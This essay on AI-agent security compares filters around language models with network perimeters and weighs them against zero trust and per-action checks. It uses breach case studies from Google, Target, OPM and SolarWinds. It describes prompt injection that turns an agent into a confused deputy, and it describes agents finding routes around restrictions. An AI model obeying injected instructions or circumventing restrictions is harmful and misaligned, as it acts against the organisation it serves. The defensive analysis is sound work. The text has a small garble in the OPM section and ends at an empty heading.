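# Why perimeter filtering around language models may fail as agents gain internal access

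## The argument: filters around a model compared with walls around a network

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, such as an answer to a question or code that follows an instruction. Companies that offer these models commonly put one filter on the text going in and another on the text coming out, and either can block what it rates as harmful. Businesses now also connect the models to their own email, databases and servers so that the models can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some security specialists argue that filters should not be the main defence for this use. They compare the filters to the guarded boundary of a corporate network, which did little to stop an intruder who had already got past it.

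### Castles, moats and zero trust

Under perimeter security, employees get access by being on the right network. In the ordinary case that Google (2019) describes, someone in the office reaches the company's services directly, while someone in a coffee shop first connects through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel that in effect puts the laptop on the office network. A firewall at the boundary blocks outsiders. People call this design castle-and-moat because it guards the boundary but checks very little inside it.

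Ward and Beyer (2014) write in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has fairly easy access to the whole internal network. Moving from the first system entered to others on the same network is known as lateral movement. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) rank it among the biggest challenges for federal agencies. They also write that a modern enterprise no longer has a single perimeter to guard, because it has several internal networks, remote offices, staff at home and services in the cloud.

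Their alternative is zero trust, which they define as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions on each request while treating the network as already compromised. No request is trusted because of its origin, and each decision gives a person or program only the access needed for the current task, a rule called least privilege.

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision. Suppose an employee's laptop requests a payroll file. The enforcement point, which stands between the laptop and the file, forwards the request. The decision point applies the organisation's policy to the information it has about the user, the device and the circumstances, such as the time of day or unusual recent behaviour. If it allows the request, it issues a credential for that session and instructs the enforcement point to open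 the connection. It can revoke the permission later.

The area behind an enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted up to the level established at the last checkpoint. The NIST document uses an airport as an example. Passengers go through security screening and then wait near the gates with staff and aircrew, and everyone there is considered trusted. The checkpoint can apply no further policy to people who have already passed it. NIST therefore advises making the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

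The design has seven tenets. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. All communication needs protection, wherever it starts on the network. Access to a resource lasts for one session, carries only the privileges needed, and does not extend to other resources. Access policy is dynamic and takes account of identity, device state and behaviour. The organisation monitors the condition of all its equipment, strictly authenticates and authorises before allowing access, and collects data on all of this to improve its policy.

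These tenets are looser than the slogan "never trust, always verify" suggests. Rose and colleagues accept that a requester may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", and they call the tenets an ideal that few organisations will fully meet. They expect most enterprises to combine zero trust with perimeter defences. A check per session may be enough for a clerk who opens a few files, but it is a much weaker control on a program that can make hundreds of requests in one session.

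The idea is older than the NIST document. The US Department of Defense published a plan, called "black core", to move security from the perimeter to individual transactions. In January 2004 security chiefs from large companies founded the Jericho Forum, which publicised "de-perimeterisation", the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the approach "zero trust" in 2010, although Stephen Marsh had used the phrase in a doctoral thesis in 1994. Google described its own version, BeyondCorp, in 2014. NIST published its definition in August 2020, and a presidential order of May 2021 directed federal agencies to adopt the design. In June 2025 NIST added a practice guide, for which it and 24 collaborators built 19 example systems from commercial products.

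### From filtered chatbot to agent

An input/output classifier is a model that scores text entering or leaving a language model and blocks what it judges harmful. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, is a small language model trained further to sort text into hazard categories. *The Guardians* (2026), a survey of seven such products, notes that every major cloud provider now sells one. A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Setting a stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but usually raises the false alarm rate.

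Nearly all the danger from a chatbot comes from the text it produces. If that text would be a recipe for a poison, a filter that blocks the recipe prevents the harm.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. The model produces a structured line of text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a database query. Ordinary software around the model runs the query and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then produces the next call. This repeats until the task is finished, so many of the important actions happen between the user's request and the final answer.

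Internal access makes agents both valuable and risky. It consists of the credentials, files, network routes or tools that let them act on an organisation's own systems. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent with modest access that helps with the company's security incidents. It can read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft a document after an incident. Other agents get much more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand twelve months earlier. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has.

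Internal access changes a filter's job, partly because the harm now lies in an action, and the wording of an action can be a poor guide to its effect. *AgentTrust: Runtime Safety Evaluation and Interception for AI Agent Tool Use* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on a machine. Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, but what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion.

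The agent also reads web pages, emails, documents and the results of its own tool calls. This text enters the same stream as the user's messages, and the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data within it. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Cunningham (2026), in *Agentic Zero Trust*, traces the term to Norm Hardy in 1988 and adds that a language model is a worse case than Hardy's because its behaviour varies with its context and it has no stable policy of its own.

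### The argument in steps

The case against filters runs as follows.

The first premise is that a network perimeter decides at the boundary what to let in, then trusts whatever is inside to the extent that decision justified.

The second premise is that some intruders get past any boundary and can then move laterally, because systems inside the network trust each other. One missed intruder can therefore compromise far more than the first machine.

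The third premise is that an input/output classifier is also a check at a boundary. It leaves an implicit trust zone behind it, where the agent's tool calls take effect without another check.

Premise 4: Some harmful text gets past any classifier, because a classifier deals in probabilities and an attacker can rephrase and try again.

The fifth premise is that an agent with internal access already has the credentials and routes that a network intruder has to gain through lateral movement. A single miss by the filter can therefore cause damage deep inside the organisation.

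First conclusion: As the main defence of agents with internal access, filtering at the edge will fail in the way that perimeters failed.

Premise 6: Networks became safer when organisations moved the decision to each request, close to the resource.

Second conclusion: Organisations should adopt per-action verification, which means deciding on each tool call of an agent, outside the agent, before it takes effect.

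Someone could accept that filters will fail and still doubt that the solution used for networks will work on agents. Premise 6 needs its own evidence, because a well-reasoned design can still perform poorly in practice.

The analogy depends on Premise 3, and Premise 3 depends on whether anything checks the agent's actions after the filter has passed the text. That varies with how a company has built its system, so the premise will be true of only some deployments. One objection is that a classifier examines the contents of every message, whereas a firewall or a VPN login mostly checks who is connecting and from where. But NIST's airport comparison still applies, because airport screening is also a search, and the boarding area behind it is an implicit trust zone.

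### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

A 2026 essay published by O'Reilly argues that a team relying on filtering for prompt injection is defending "the wrong perimeter", since "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". The essay also identifies the error one would expect from the network analogy, which is trusting an agent's traffic because it comes from inside the company's own systems.

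Brauchler (2025), of the security firm NCC Group, used a different comparison in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Brauchler asked the audience to imagine that engineers had invented the web application firewall in 1991, when every web page was static, and had then relied on it as their first and often only defence as the web grew more complicated. Vulnerabilities would have persisted behind the firewall. In Brauchler's view, guardrails, the industry's term for filters around a model, add protection but are not a security boundary. Firms with a commercial interest make the same argument. Xage, which sells products that enforce zero trust, calls guardrails a useful first layer that cannot be the foundation.

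Others think zero trust itself needs rebuilding before it can help. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the 2020 NIST design has no threat model for AI agents (an account of who would attack them and how). Cunningham calls zero trust necessary but insufficient, arguing that its designers had human users and predictable software in mind.

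The main reply is that nobody proposed filters as the only defence. Anthropic describes safeguards at several levels, including usage policies, model training, testing for harmful outputs and real-time enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says developers should defend their models against prompt injection, while the companies that deploy agents add sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a complete design would include both Llama Guard, which addresses harmful text, and a check on tool calls, which addresses unauthorised actions.

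This reply is correct about what the developers recommend, and the two sides disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. The O'Reilly essay says input filtering is necessary and none of it should be abandoned. Anthropic concedes that protection in the model layer, including classifiers, can never be fully effective and cannot stand alone. The remaining dispute is about what companies actually do. The critics say many run agents with filters and little else, but neither Brauchler's slides nor the O'Reilly essay gives a count. If the critics are wrong, the first conclusion is true but describes few real systems.

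### Where a check sits and what decides

Much of the debate mixes two separate questions. The first is whether to check at the edge of the system or at each action. The second is whether a fixed rule or a model makes the decision.

| | A fixed rule decides | A model decides |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge | A firewall; a list of permitted outbound network addresses | An input/output classifier |
| At each action | A spending limit on every payment | A classifier that reviews every tool call |

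A classifier that reviews every tool call differs from a perimeter because it leaves no zone behind it where further actions go unexamined. It may have a high miss rate, but the argument against walls does not apply to it, so any objection to it has to be about using models as judges. O'Reilly's essay makes that objection, arguing that asking a second model whether an action looks dangerous brings back the same vulnerability one layer down. It gives the example of a purchasing agent bound by a written contract that ordinary code enforces. The contract caps any invoice at $50,000, requires human approval above $10,000 and accepts only registered vendors. If an injected instruction leads the agent to approve $1.2 million, the code rejects the call regardless of the reason behind it.

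Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, agree about where access should be checked but not about what should make the decision. They work on security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and think that applying zero trust at the level of whole applications has become too coarse. In their example, a sales agent with permission to read sales reports queries a sensitive planning document. The older check allows the query because the machine and identities are valid. Their design checks access to that particular document and considers whether the person behind the agent has any work that involves it. Fixed rules set a "floor" that always applies, and a model reasons about context in addition to those rules.

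Early evidence on whether rules or a model should decide which actions to allow is mixed. A separate paper also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), subtitled *A Self-Improving Trust Layer for AI-Agent Actions*, found that hand-written rules were right on 48% of realistic cases that their writers had not prepared for, compared with about 84–85% for a strong general-purpose model. But *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* calculates that if one action in a hundred is an attack, only 22.7% of the alarms from the best locally run model would be genuine. A rule for whether a particular email should leave the company is much harder to write than a spending limit.

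Perimeters can also be useful for containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach, for example with a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) or rules on outbound network traffic. A sandbox is a perimeter that faces inwards, and Anthropic says that a "tight perimeter" of this sort lets a company relax its supervision of individual actions. The castle analogy is therefore an argument against trusting whatever a boundary has let through, rather than against boundaries themselves.

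### Three sources of harm

The castle story has one villain, the outsider. Agents can do harm in three ways, which Anthropic separates as follows:

- **User misuse.** The person in charge of the agent directs it to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness.
- **External attack.** An outsider reaches the agent through files, tools or the network, often by prompt injection.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for, perhaps because it misread the situation or found a route to its goal around a restriction.

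The perimeter analogy fits external attacks best. A misbehaving model has not crossed a boundary, and its input may contain nothing harmful for a classifier to detect. Misuse by an authorised user is literally an insider problem, and Clinton likens an agent that drifts from its user's intent to an insider attack. Clinton also notes that the security industry treats insider risk as a separate discipline from perimeter defence.

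Per-action verification does not solve all of these problems either. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls will not prevent agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. Some designs therefore label each piece of data with its provenance, meaning where it came from, such as the user, a web page or an email. Brauchler recommends using such labels to take away an agent's more dangerous tools once it has read something an attacker could have written. Provenance helps against injection, but it is little use when the instruction came from the user or when the agent acts without one.

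Suppose the purchasing contract checks a $9,000 invoice from a registered vendor. The employee may be colluding with the vendor, a stranger may have planted the request in an email, or the agent may have misread a thread and approved a bill the company never owed. The contract allows the invoice in all three cases because the amount and the vendor's name are the same.

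## Case reports: how intruders moved once inside corporate networks

A few famous breaches provide much of the support for the argument's second premise, that one missed intruder can compromise far more than the first machine. Google replaced its perimeter after one of them, and a congressional committee recommended zero trust to the whole federal government after another.

Four breaches have public accounts detailed enough to compare how the intruder passed the boundary, what the systems inside trusted, what the intruder reached before anyone noticed, and which control would have stopped the spread. The last of these is the least certain, because nobody can rerun a breach with a different control in place.

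### Google, 2009

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate systems. The attackers stole intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

Google kept the details of the attack secret, so this account comes from *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010), a New York Times report that relied on one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the investigation. An employee in China clicked a link in an instant message and reached a malicious website, which gave the intruders access to that employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of software developers at the California headquarters, and then took control of the developers' code repository. It contained Gaia, the program that signed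 users and employees in to almost all of Google's web services. The intruders copied the program but apparently took no Gmail passwords in the raid, which lasted less than two days.

The boundary gave little protection here because the first computer was already inside it, used by someone authorized to be there. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later said that the company had been building high walls, but attackers who got past them had "wide internal access".

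A rule that blocked connections from an ordinary employee's computer to the developers' computers would probably have stopped the attack partway. A check at the repository alone seems weaker, because by then the intruders were working through machines whose owners were authorised to read the code. The check would have had to detect that those machines were compromised. Google learned of the theft quickly, so slow detection does not explain the loss.

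### Target, 2013

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is the official account of the breach at Target, one of the largest American retailers. Committee staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of it are provisional.

Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's network for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. Attackers sent Fazio emails carrying malware and stole its login at least two months before the breach. They entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, and by 30 November they had installed malware on most of the tills in Target's American stores. The malware copied card details from each till's memory as customers paid. The attackers began sending the data out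 on 2 December.

The thieves took about 40 million card numbers, along with names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses for up to 70 million customers. Target said it didn't know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December, thirty days after the thieves first entered its network.

Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got from a refrigeration contractor's login to Target's tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the vendors' portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Outside analysts suspected that the attackers had used a default account belonging to IT management software. In either case, some part of the internal network accepted connections from a source it should have refused.

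Proper isolation of the payment systems is the control most relevant to the spread. The committee's staff also suggested a list of approved programs for sensitive machines, which would have stopped the malware at the last step, and a list of approved destinations for outgoing files. The second list would not have stopped the attackers from moving through the network, but it might have kept them from getting the card data out, because they sent it in plain text to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia.

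### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014–2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which serves as the US government's human resources department, held background check files on people who needed security clearances. Two intruders were in its network at once. On 20 March 2014 the government's computer emergency team warned OPM that someone was taking data from the network, according to Krebs on Security (2016), which cites the congressional report. OPM decided to watch this first intruder for a while to learn more.

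On 7 May, while OPM was watching the first intruder, a second logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor, and installed a back door. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May in an operation it called the "Big Bang", and believed its network was clean.

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) traces the second intruder's path. In June 2014 the intruder opened a remote session on servers that supported background investigations, and probably reached OPM's mainframe. The intruderYou took the background files in July and August. In December the intruder crossed from OPM's network into a Department of the Interior data centre and took the OPM personnel records stored there. The intruder took fingerprint data around 26 March 2015. OPM reported suspicious traffic on 15 April 2015, 343 days after the contractor login. In all, the intruder took 21.5 million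 people's background files, 4.2 million personnel records and 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

The network accepted a contractor's login from anyone who entered it. The intruder then obtained more powerful credentials, which worked on one system after another, including systems in another department's building. Documents that the first intruder had taken may have helped. A witness told the committee that some of them might contain account names, machine names and network addresses for the critical systems.

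The committee was unusually definite that two-factor authentication for remote logins, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would have "precluded continued access" by the intruder. Federal rules had long required it, but OPM adopted it only in early 2015. The most specific remedy in the best-known official argument for zero trust is therefore a stronger check at the network boundary. It had to be in place early, because an intruder with a working back door may no longer need the login page.

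The committee recommended zero trust too, reasoning that in both intrusions the attackers started with compromised credentials and then moved throughout the network "once inside the perimeter" (quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Congress to Bureaucrats*). Limiting KeyPoint's account to KeyPoint's own cases would have addressed that movement more directly, but it would not have restricted the stronger accounts the intruder acquired later.

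### SolarWinds, 2020

Stronger perimeter defenses might have kept out the intruders who stole data from Target and OPM. It is much harder to say what kind of perimeter defense would have helped the customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks and manages the devices on them.

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds. The company's chief executive said the break-in happened as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's earlier *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) dates the start of the campaign to September 2019. The intruders first did a dry run with harmless code. From February 2020 they hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds then included in its Orion updates, and nearly 18,000 customers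 received a compromised update.

The intruders exploited only a smaller group of valuable targets, including several federal agencies, mainly for espionage. The security firm FireEye found an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the intruders first planted the hidden code, and told SolarWinds. Federal agencies had kept uneven records, which limited the evidence investigators could collect, so the public account of what the intruders reached may be incomplete.

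The update carried SolarWinds's digital signature. A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, and both were true of this one. A signature check at the perimeter would have been right to pass the update on that basis. A customer who refused it would have been ignoring the ordinary security advice to install updates promptly.

If one of these agencies had followed the NIST design exactly, the decision point would have allowed its Orion server to connect to a network switch, because the machine was known, its identity was valid, and Orion makes that kind of request every day. Least privilege helps less than usual here, because network management software legitimately needs to reach much of the network.

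Zero trust would have been more effective once the intruders went beyond Orion's normal work. A monitoring server has no obvious reason to open a mailbox, and a new access check at the mailbox might well have blocked it, unless the intruders had by then obtained an identity allowed to read the mail. Microsoft reported that the intruders had also compromised some of its cloud platforms, so they could move beyond the first product.

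Containment looks more promising. The back door was useful only while the intruders could communicate with it. Microsoft and other companies eventually redirected traffic away from the intruders' web domain, which GAO describes as a way to make the malicious code ineffective. An agency that had let its Orion server contact only a short list of approved addresses would plausibly have had the same protection from the first day. GAO does not make that claim, but it seems to follow from how the response worked.

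### How much blame the perimeter deserves

The records offer good support for several explanations of these intrusions besides the usual one, that perimeter defences fail. People usually conclude from that explanation that organisations should check everything inside their networks.

Target's security team did not respond to several warnings of the attack. An intrusion detection product from FireEye raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed the malware that would carry the data out, beginning on 30 November, two days before any data left. Symantec's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The team had also not allowed the FireEye product to delete malware automatically. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms.

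Target had checks inside its network, and they identified the malware. They failed because they only raised alarms that no one acted on. In NIST's terms, the company had something close to a decision point with no enforcement point attached. Moving checks inward would not have fixed this, and adding more could have made it worse by producing more alarms.

OPM's inspector general had warned about basic security for years. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the agency's long inability to put basic security measures in place was "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". Its budget figures support that conclusion, since OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2015, the least of the 24 agencies listed, while holding some of the most sensitive files in government.

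A defender of perimeter security could reasonably argue that the perimeter was poorly maintained in both cases. Target rarely asked its small contractors for two-factor authentication, and the Senate staff wrote that weaker security at the perimeter may have contributed to the theft. Target had also passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, two months before the breach, so passing an assessment is evidently weak evidence that a perimeter is well maintained.

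The defence is weaker for the other two cases. Google had capable security staff who noticed quickly, yet the intruders reached the source code of its password system within two days. SolarWinds's customers had no obvious mistake at the perimeter to correct. Trust inside the boundary explains the most in these two cases, but each has a weakness as evidence. The account of Google's internal trust comes from an anonymous source and from the speeches of an executive who was promoting the company's replacement design. *In Madrid, a pitch for “open security”* (Walker, 2022) describes the old network as having "no interior defenses" at all, a stronger claim than Walker made three months earlier. In the SolarWinds case, the remedy that follows from the moral would have worked only in part.

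The Senate report's method also makes it hard to single out one cause. Its staff used the "kill chain", a framework that researchers at Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. It divides an intrusion into stages, from reconnaissance to the final theft, and assumes that the attacker must complete every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. Anyone who applies it to a successful attack will find a missed opportunity at almost every stage, as the staff did. They proposed remedies for the contractor's email, the vendor login, the alerts, the default accounts, the tills and the outgoing traffic, any one of which might have been enough. The analysis therefore cannot show that poor isolation inside the network was more to blame than the unanswered alarms.

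Zero trust drew objections as a remedy even at the time. Jacob Olcott, a former counsel to the House Homeland Security Committee, told TechNewsWorld that the government cannot necessarily impose it on its contractors' employees. His objection matters because intruders entered both Target and OPM through contractors. An agency can check each request from a contractor's office without controlling the office, but it cannot easily judge whether the person behind a valid request is the contractor or a thief.

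### Networks that never get a report

Congress investigates networks after they are breached, so the published cases consist of perimeters that failed. That would be true whether perimeters stopped half of all attempts or 9,999 in every 10,000, and the case reports therefore cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

Leo Taddeo, a former head of the FBI's cyber division in New York, told TechNewsWorld that nearly every intrusion his office investigated began with a foothold inside the perimeter. That is almost true by definition, since attacks that never gain a foothold seldom become intrusion cases, a selection effect that even experienced people can overlook.

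The same problem affects the step from entry to spread. An intruder who takes over one laptop and gets no further is unlikely to become the subject of a congressional report. Lateral movement therefore appears in all the famous cases, and we can't tell from them how often an intruder who gets in moves further.

Case reports also understate how often perimeters fail, because they leave out intrusions that stayed hidden. Walker said that some of the companies attacked alongside Google either had not discovered the attacks or had not wanted to disclose them. Markoff reported that the great majority of the more than two dozen victims had never acknowledged an intrusion, and that at one well-known Silicon Valley company the traces went back more than two years. The networks with the worst monitoring may be missing from the record because nobody noticed the intrusions. Since case reports also omit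 attacks that the perimeter stopped, which makes failure look more common than it is, nobody can tell from the reports alone which error is larger.

SolarWinds is the only one of the four cases with a rough total against which to compare the number of deeper intrusions. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the intruders went further with only some of them. As far as the public accounts show, the intruders chose the targets they wanted and left the rest alone, so those customers should not be counted as successful defences.

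Case reports are much better evidence of mechanism. They show that a single accepted login or update can lead to the loss of millions of records, and roughly how, which is the minimum needed to support the second premise.

### The pattern to compare with agents

Four conditions describe what the breaches have in common, with one exception and one gap in the evidence:

1. The intruder came in by a route that the boundary was built to accept: an employee's computer, a vendor's login, a contractor's login, a supplier's update.
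2. The access that followed was far wider than the task behind that route required. SolarWinds is the exception, because Orion's task really did require wide access.
3. The damage came from later steps inside the network, and no system that was able to refuse a step compared it with the purpose of the original access. For Target this is an inference, since the path to the tills is unknown.
4. Nobody stopped the intruder before the data had left. Google noticed soon afterwards, and the others took between a month and the better part of a year.

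Each condition has a counterpart that an administrator can check for in a deployed agent. An agent that reads a supplier's email at its user's request is taking in text by an accepted route. The administrator can list the agent's credentials to see whether they are wider than the task requires, and can check whether something outside the agent compares each tool call with the task before the call takes effect. Where the credentials are narrow, or where calls are checked in time, these breaches give no reason to predict the same failure. All four breaches began with an outsider, so they bear only on external attacks.

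One reason an agent poses a greater risk than these intruders is that, if it can search a company's internal documents, it has from the first day the kind of information they had to find. The intruders at Google had access to an internal directory, called Moma, that listed what each employee worked on, and Markoff suggests they used it to find the right developers. At OPM, the stolen manuals amounted to a map. At Target, files on a public supplier site may have revealed the layout of the internal network.

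The other difference is that an agent may finish its work before anyone reads a warning. Target had two days between the first FireEye alert and the first outgoing data, and OPM had about two months between the contractor login and the first theft of background files.

The exception in the second condition may be the most relevant case. An agent that files expense claims is like Fazio, the refrigeration contractor, in that it can do its job with very little access. An agent that keeps a company's servers running is more like Orion. Limiting its access to what the job needs would leave most of that access in place.

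## Measurements: how perimeters and zero trust have performed

Famous breaches can't show how often perimeters fail, so the argument also needs counts. Several exist for perimeters, covering errors in companies' firewall settings, how far government testers got when they broke in with permission, and the routes that real intruders took. There is much less evidence on zero trust, and it consists mostly of accounts of systems that work as designed and surveys of who has adopted them.

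### Errors in firewall settings

A firewall follows a list of rules, each of which permits or blocks a kind of traffic between certain addresses. Companies keep these lists secret, but Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University obtained enough of them to count the errors. His first study, published in 2004, checked 37 lists from firewalls made by Check Point for 12 kinds of error. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) checked for 36 kinds in 84 lists from Check Point and Cisco firewalls, collected between 2003 and 2005.

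Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so he counted only clear breaches of standard guidelines as errors. For example, he did not count letting web traffic in, because the company might run a website, but he did count letting it reach more than 256 addresses, because hardly any network has that many web servers.

Most of the firewalls were badly configured. In 42% of them, the rules let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic from outside, a common route for worms. More than 60% had a rule that let some source reach any destination using any service. The median Check Point firewall had 14 kinds of error, and the median Cisco firewall had 6.

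Complicated firewalls had more errors. For Check Point, Wool measured complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall, then adding the number of machines and groups that the rules could refer to. For Cisco, the measure was the length of the configuration file in lines, minus 50. Across both makes, the number of errors roughly followed this formula:

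errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 errors, and one with 10,000 about 22. Newer software versions made no significant difference.

The sample probably over-represents badly configured firewalls. It came from organisations that used an analysis tool from AlgoSec, a company Wool co-founded, and some of them apparently wanted the tool because their rules had become too complex to manage. The data are also two decades old and don't show whether anyone exploited the errors.

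The finding about complexity also applies to zero trust, which replaces one list of rules at the boundary with policies for many separate resources that people also have to write. But Wool advised giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. That advice supports moving checks closer to what they protect, provided each check stays simple.

### What government testers reached

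The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments, in which its staff attack a consenting organisation to see how far they can get. Four of its advisories describe tests of five organisations. The testers gained a foothold in all five, but what happened next varied.

In 2022, a CISA team tested the defenses of a large infrastructure operator and gained access at several of its sites. Multifactor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and the test ended before the team could finish its plan to access another.

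The next target was a federal civilian agency, whose defenders had no warning. The team took over one part of the network through an unpatched web server but lacked the credentials to cross into the Windows part, so it used phishing to get in. It then found unsecured administrator credentials, took full control of the Windows domain (the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers) and moved into a partner organisation's network. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase of the test. CISA (2024) recommended stronger internal divisions to slow lateral movement, and lists of permitted behaviour instead of lists of known bad behaviour.

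In the third advisory, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the team went from the outer zone of an infrastructure organisation's network to full control of its domain. The organisation's staff found early evidence of the intrusion but did not act on it promptly.

The newest advisory, from August 2026, covers two organisations that CISA attacked at the same time. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that both lost control of their domains and cloud systems, but they responded differently to the attack. At one, which Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, identifies as a water facility, the security team isolated the affected machines within minutes. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, CISA got further there only because it continued the test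 from a position of assumed access. The other, a government organisation, received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

For AI agents, the overall result matters less than how the two organisations used Conditional Access, a Microsoft cloud feature that examines the circumstances of a login before allowing it. Organisations can apply it to software as well as to people, but neither of these had done so. CISA's testers have never seen any organisation apply it to software, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). An agent with its own account would usually log in as software, so at these organisations it would have escaped one of the main zero trust checks that people go through.

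Five organisations are a small sample, and CISA publishes the tests it thinks others can learn from. The advisories still support the premise that a capable intruder gets past the boundary, at least when the intruder has months to try. They also show internal checks working, with a second login factor protecting one system and missing credentials blocking one route into another system. The quickest success came from people who were watching and had the authority to disconnect a machine.

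### How real intruders get in

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes the best-known annual count of breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, and that this method overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Only 13% began with stolen credentials (TechRadar, *Forget stolen passwords*, 2026).

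Credentials still matter a lot once an intruder is inside. According to the security vendor Passwork, Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches. If the two percentages have the same base, then in about a quarter of all breaches the intruder got in some other way and misused a login later. Of these figures, that share comes closest to measuring the second premise, because it describes intruders who exploit what internal systems accept.

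Attackers sometimes get in through flaws in the perimeter equipment itself. In Verizon's 2025 breach report, exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 20% of breaches, and 22% of those vulnerabilities were in VPNs and other devices at the network's edge, according to DomainTools. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 4% of breaches began this way. Criminals also sell access to this equipment. VPN logins make up 44% of what criminal access brokers offer, according to the 2026 edition as reported by SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials.

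SpyCloud also reports that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak or an infection with password-stealing malware in the year before the attack. This is not strong evidence that the leaks or infections led to the attacks, because credential leaks were common throughout the data. The median small organisation had seven a year and the median large one had twenty, so most organisations would have had a leak in any given year, whether or not they were later attacked.

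Verizon's count starts from incidents, so it ranks the ways attackers got in but, like the case reports, doesn't show what share of attempts the perimeter stopped.

### Google's BeyondCorp

The best-documented replacement for a perimeter is BeyondCorp, which Google built after Operation Aurora. Ward and Beyer (2014) explain how it controls which resources each person can use.

Google keeps an inventory of every device it manages and gives each one an identifying certificate. A second database records users and their groups, and is updated when their jobs change. Employees reach internal applications through a proxy on the public internet. The employee signs in, the device presents its certificate, and an access control engine decides whether this person may use this application on this device. A finance application, for example, might be open only to finance staff on managed devices. The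 engine also considers how much Google currently trusts the user and the device. A laptop that has missed a recent security update can drop to a lower level of trust and lose access to some applications.

Laptops get no extra access from being in a Google office. They join a network that resembles an outside connection and reaches little besides the internet and a few basic services.

Google could not switch everyone over at once without disrupting people's work. It first made applications work through the proxy and studied which jobs depended on which applications. It then installed a program on employees' computers to simulate the new network. At first the program only recorded traffic that the new rules would have blocked. When nearly all of a person's traffic had complied for a month, the program began to block the rest. People who could still work as normal then moved to the new network.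 Google also withdrew VPN access from people who no longer needed it.

Ward and Beyer give no total for money or staff time, but these steps clearly took a lot of both. Google also managed its employees' devices and could rewrite much of its own software, advantages that few companies share. A company that depends on bought software would be less free to route everything through a proxy.

BeyondCorp only partly supports Premise 6, that networks became safer when each request got its own decision. It shows that a very large company can work this way, but the measurements that guided the migration tracked whether employees could keep doing their jobs, not whether attacks succeeded less often.

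The new design also has an internet-facing edge, the proxy, which can contain exploitable flaws, as a VPN device can. But an attacker who gets through may gain less, because an application behind the proxy may still deny access to an unauthorized user or device.

### From working examples to adoption

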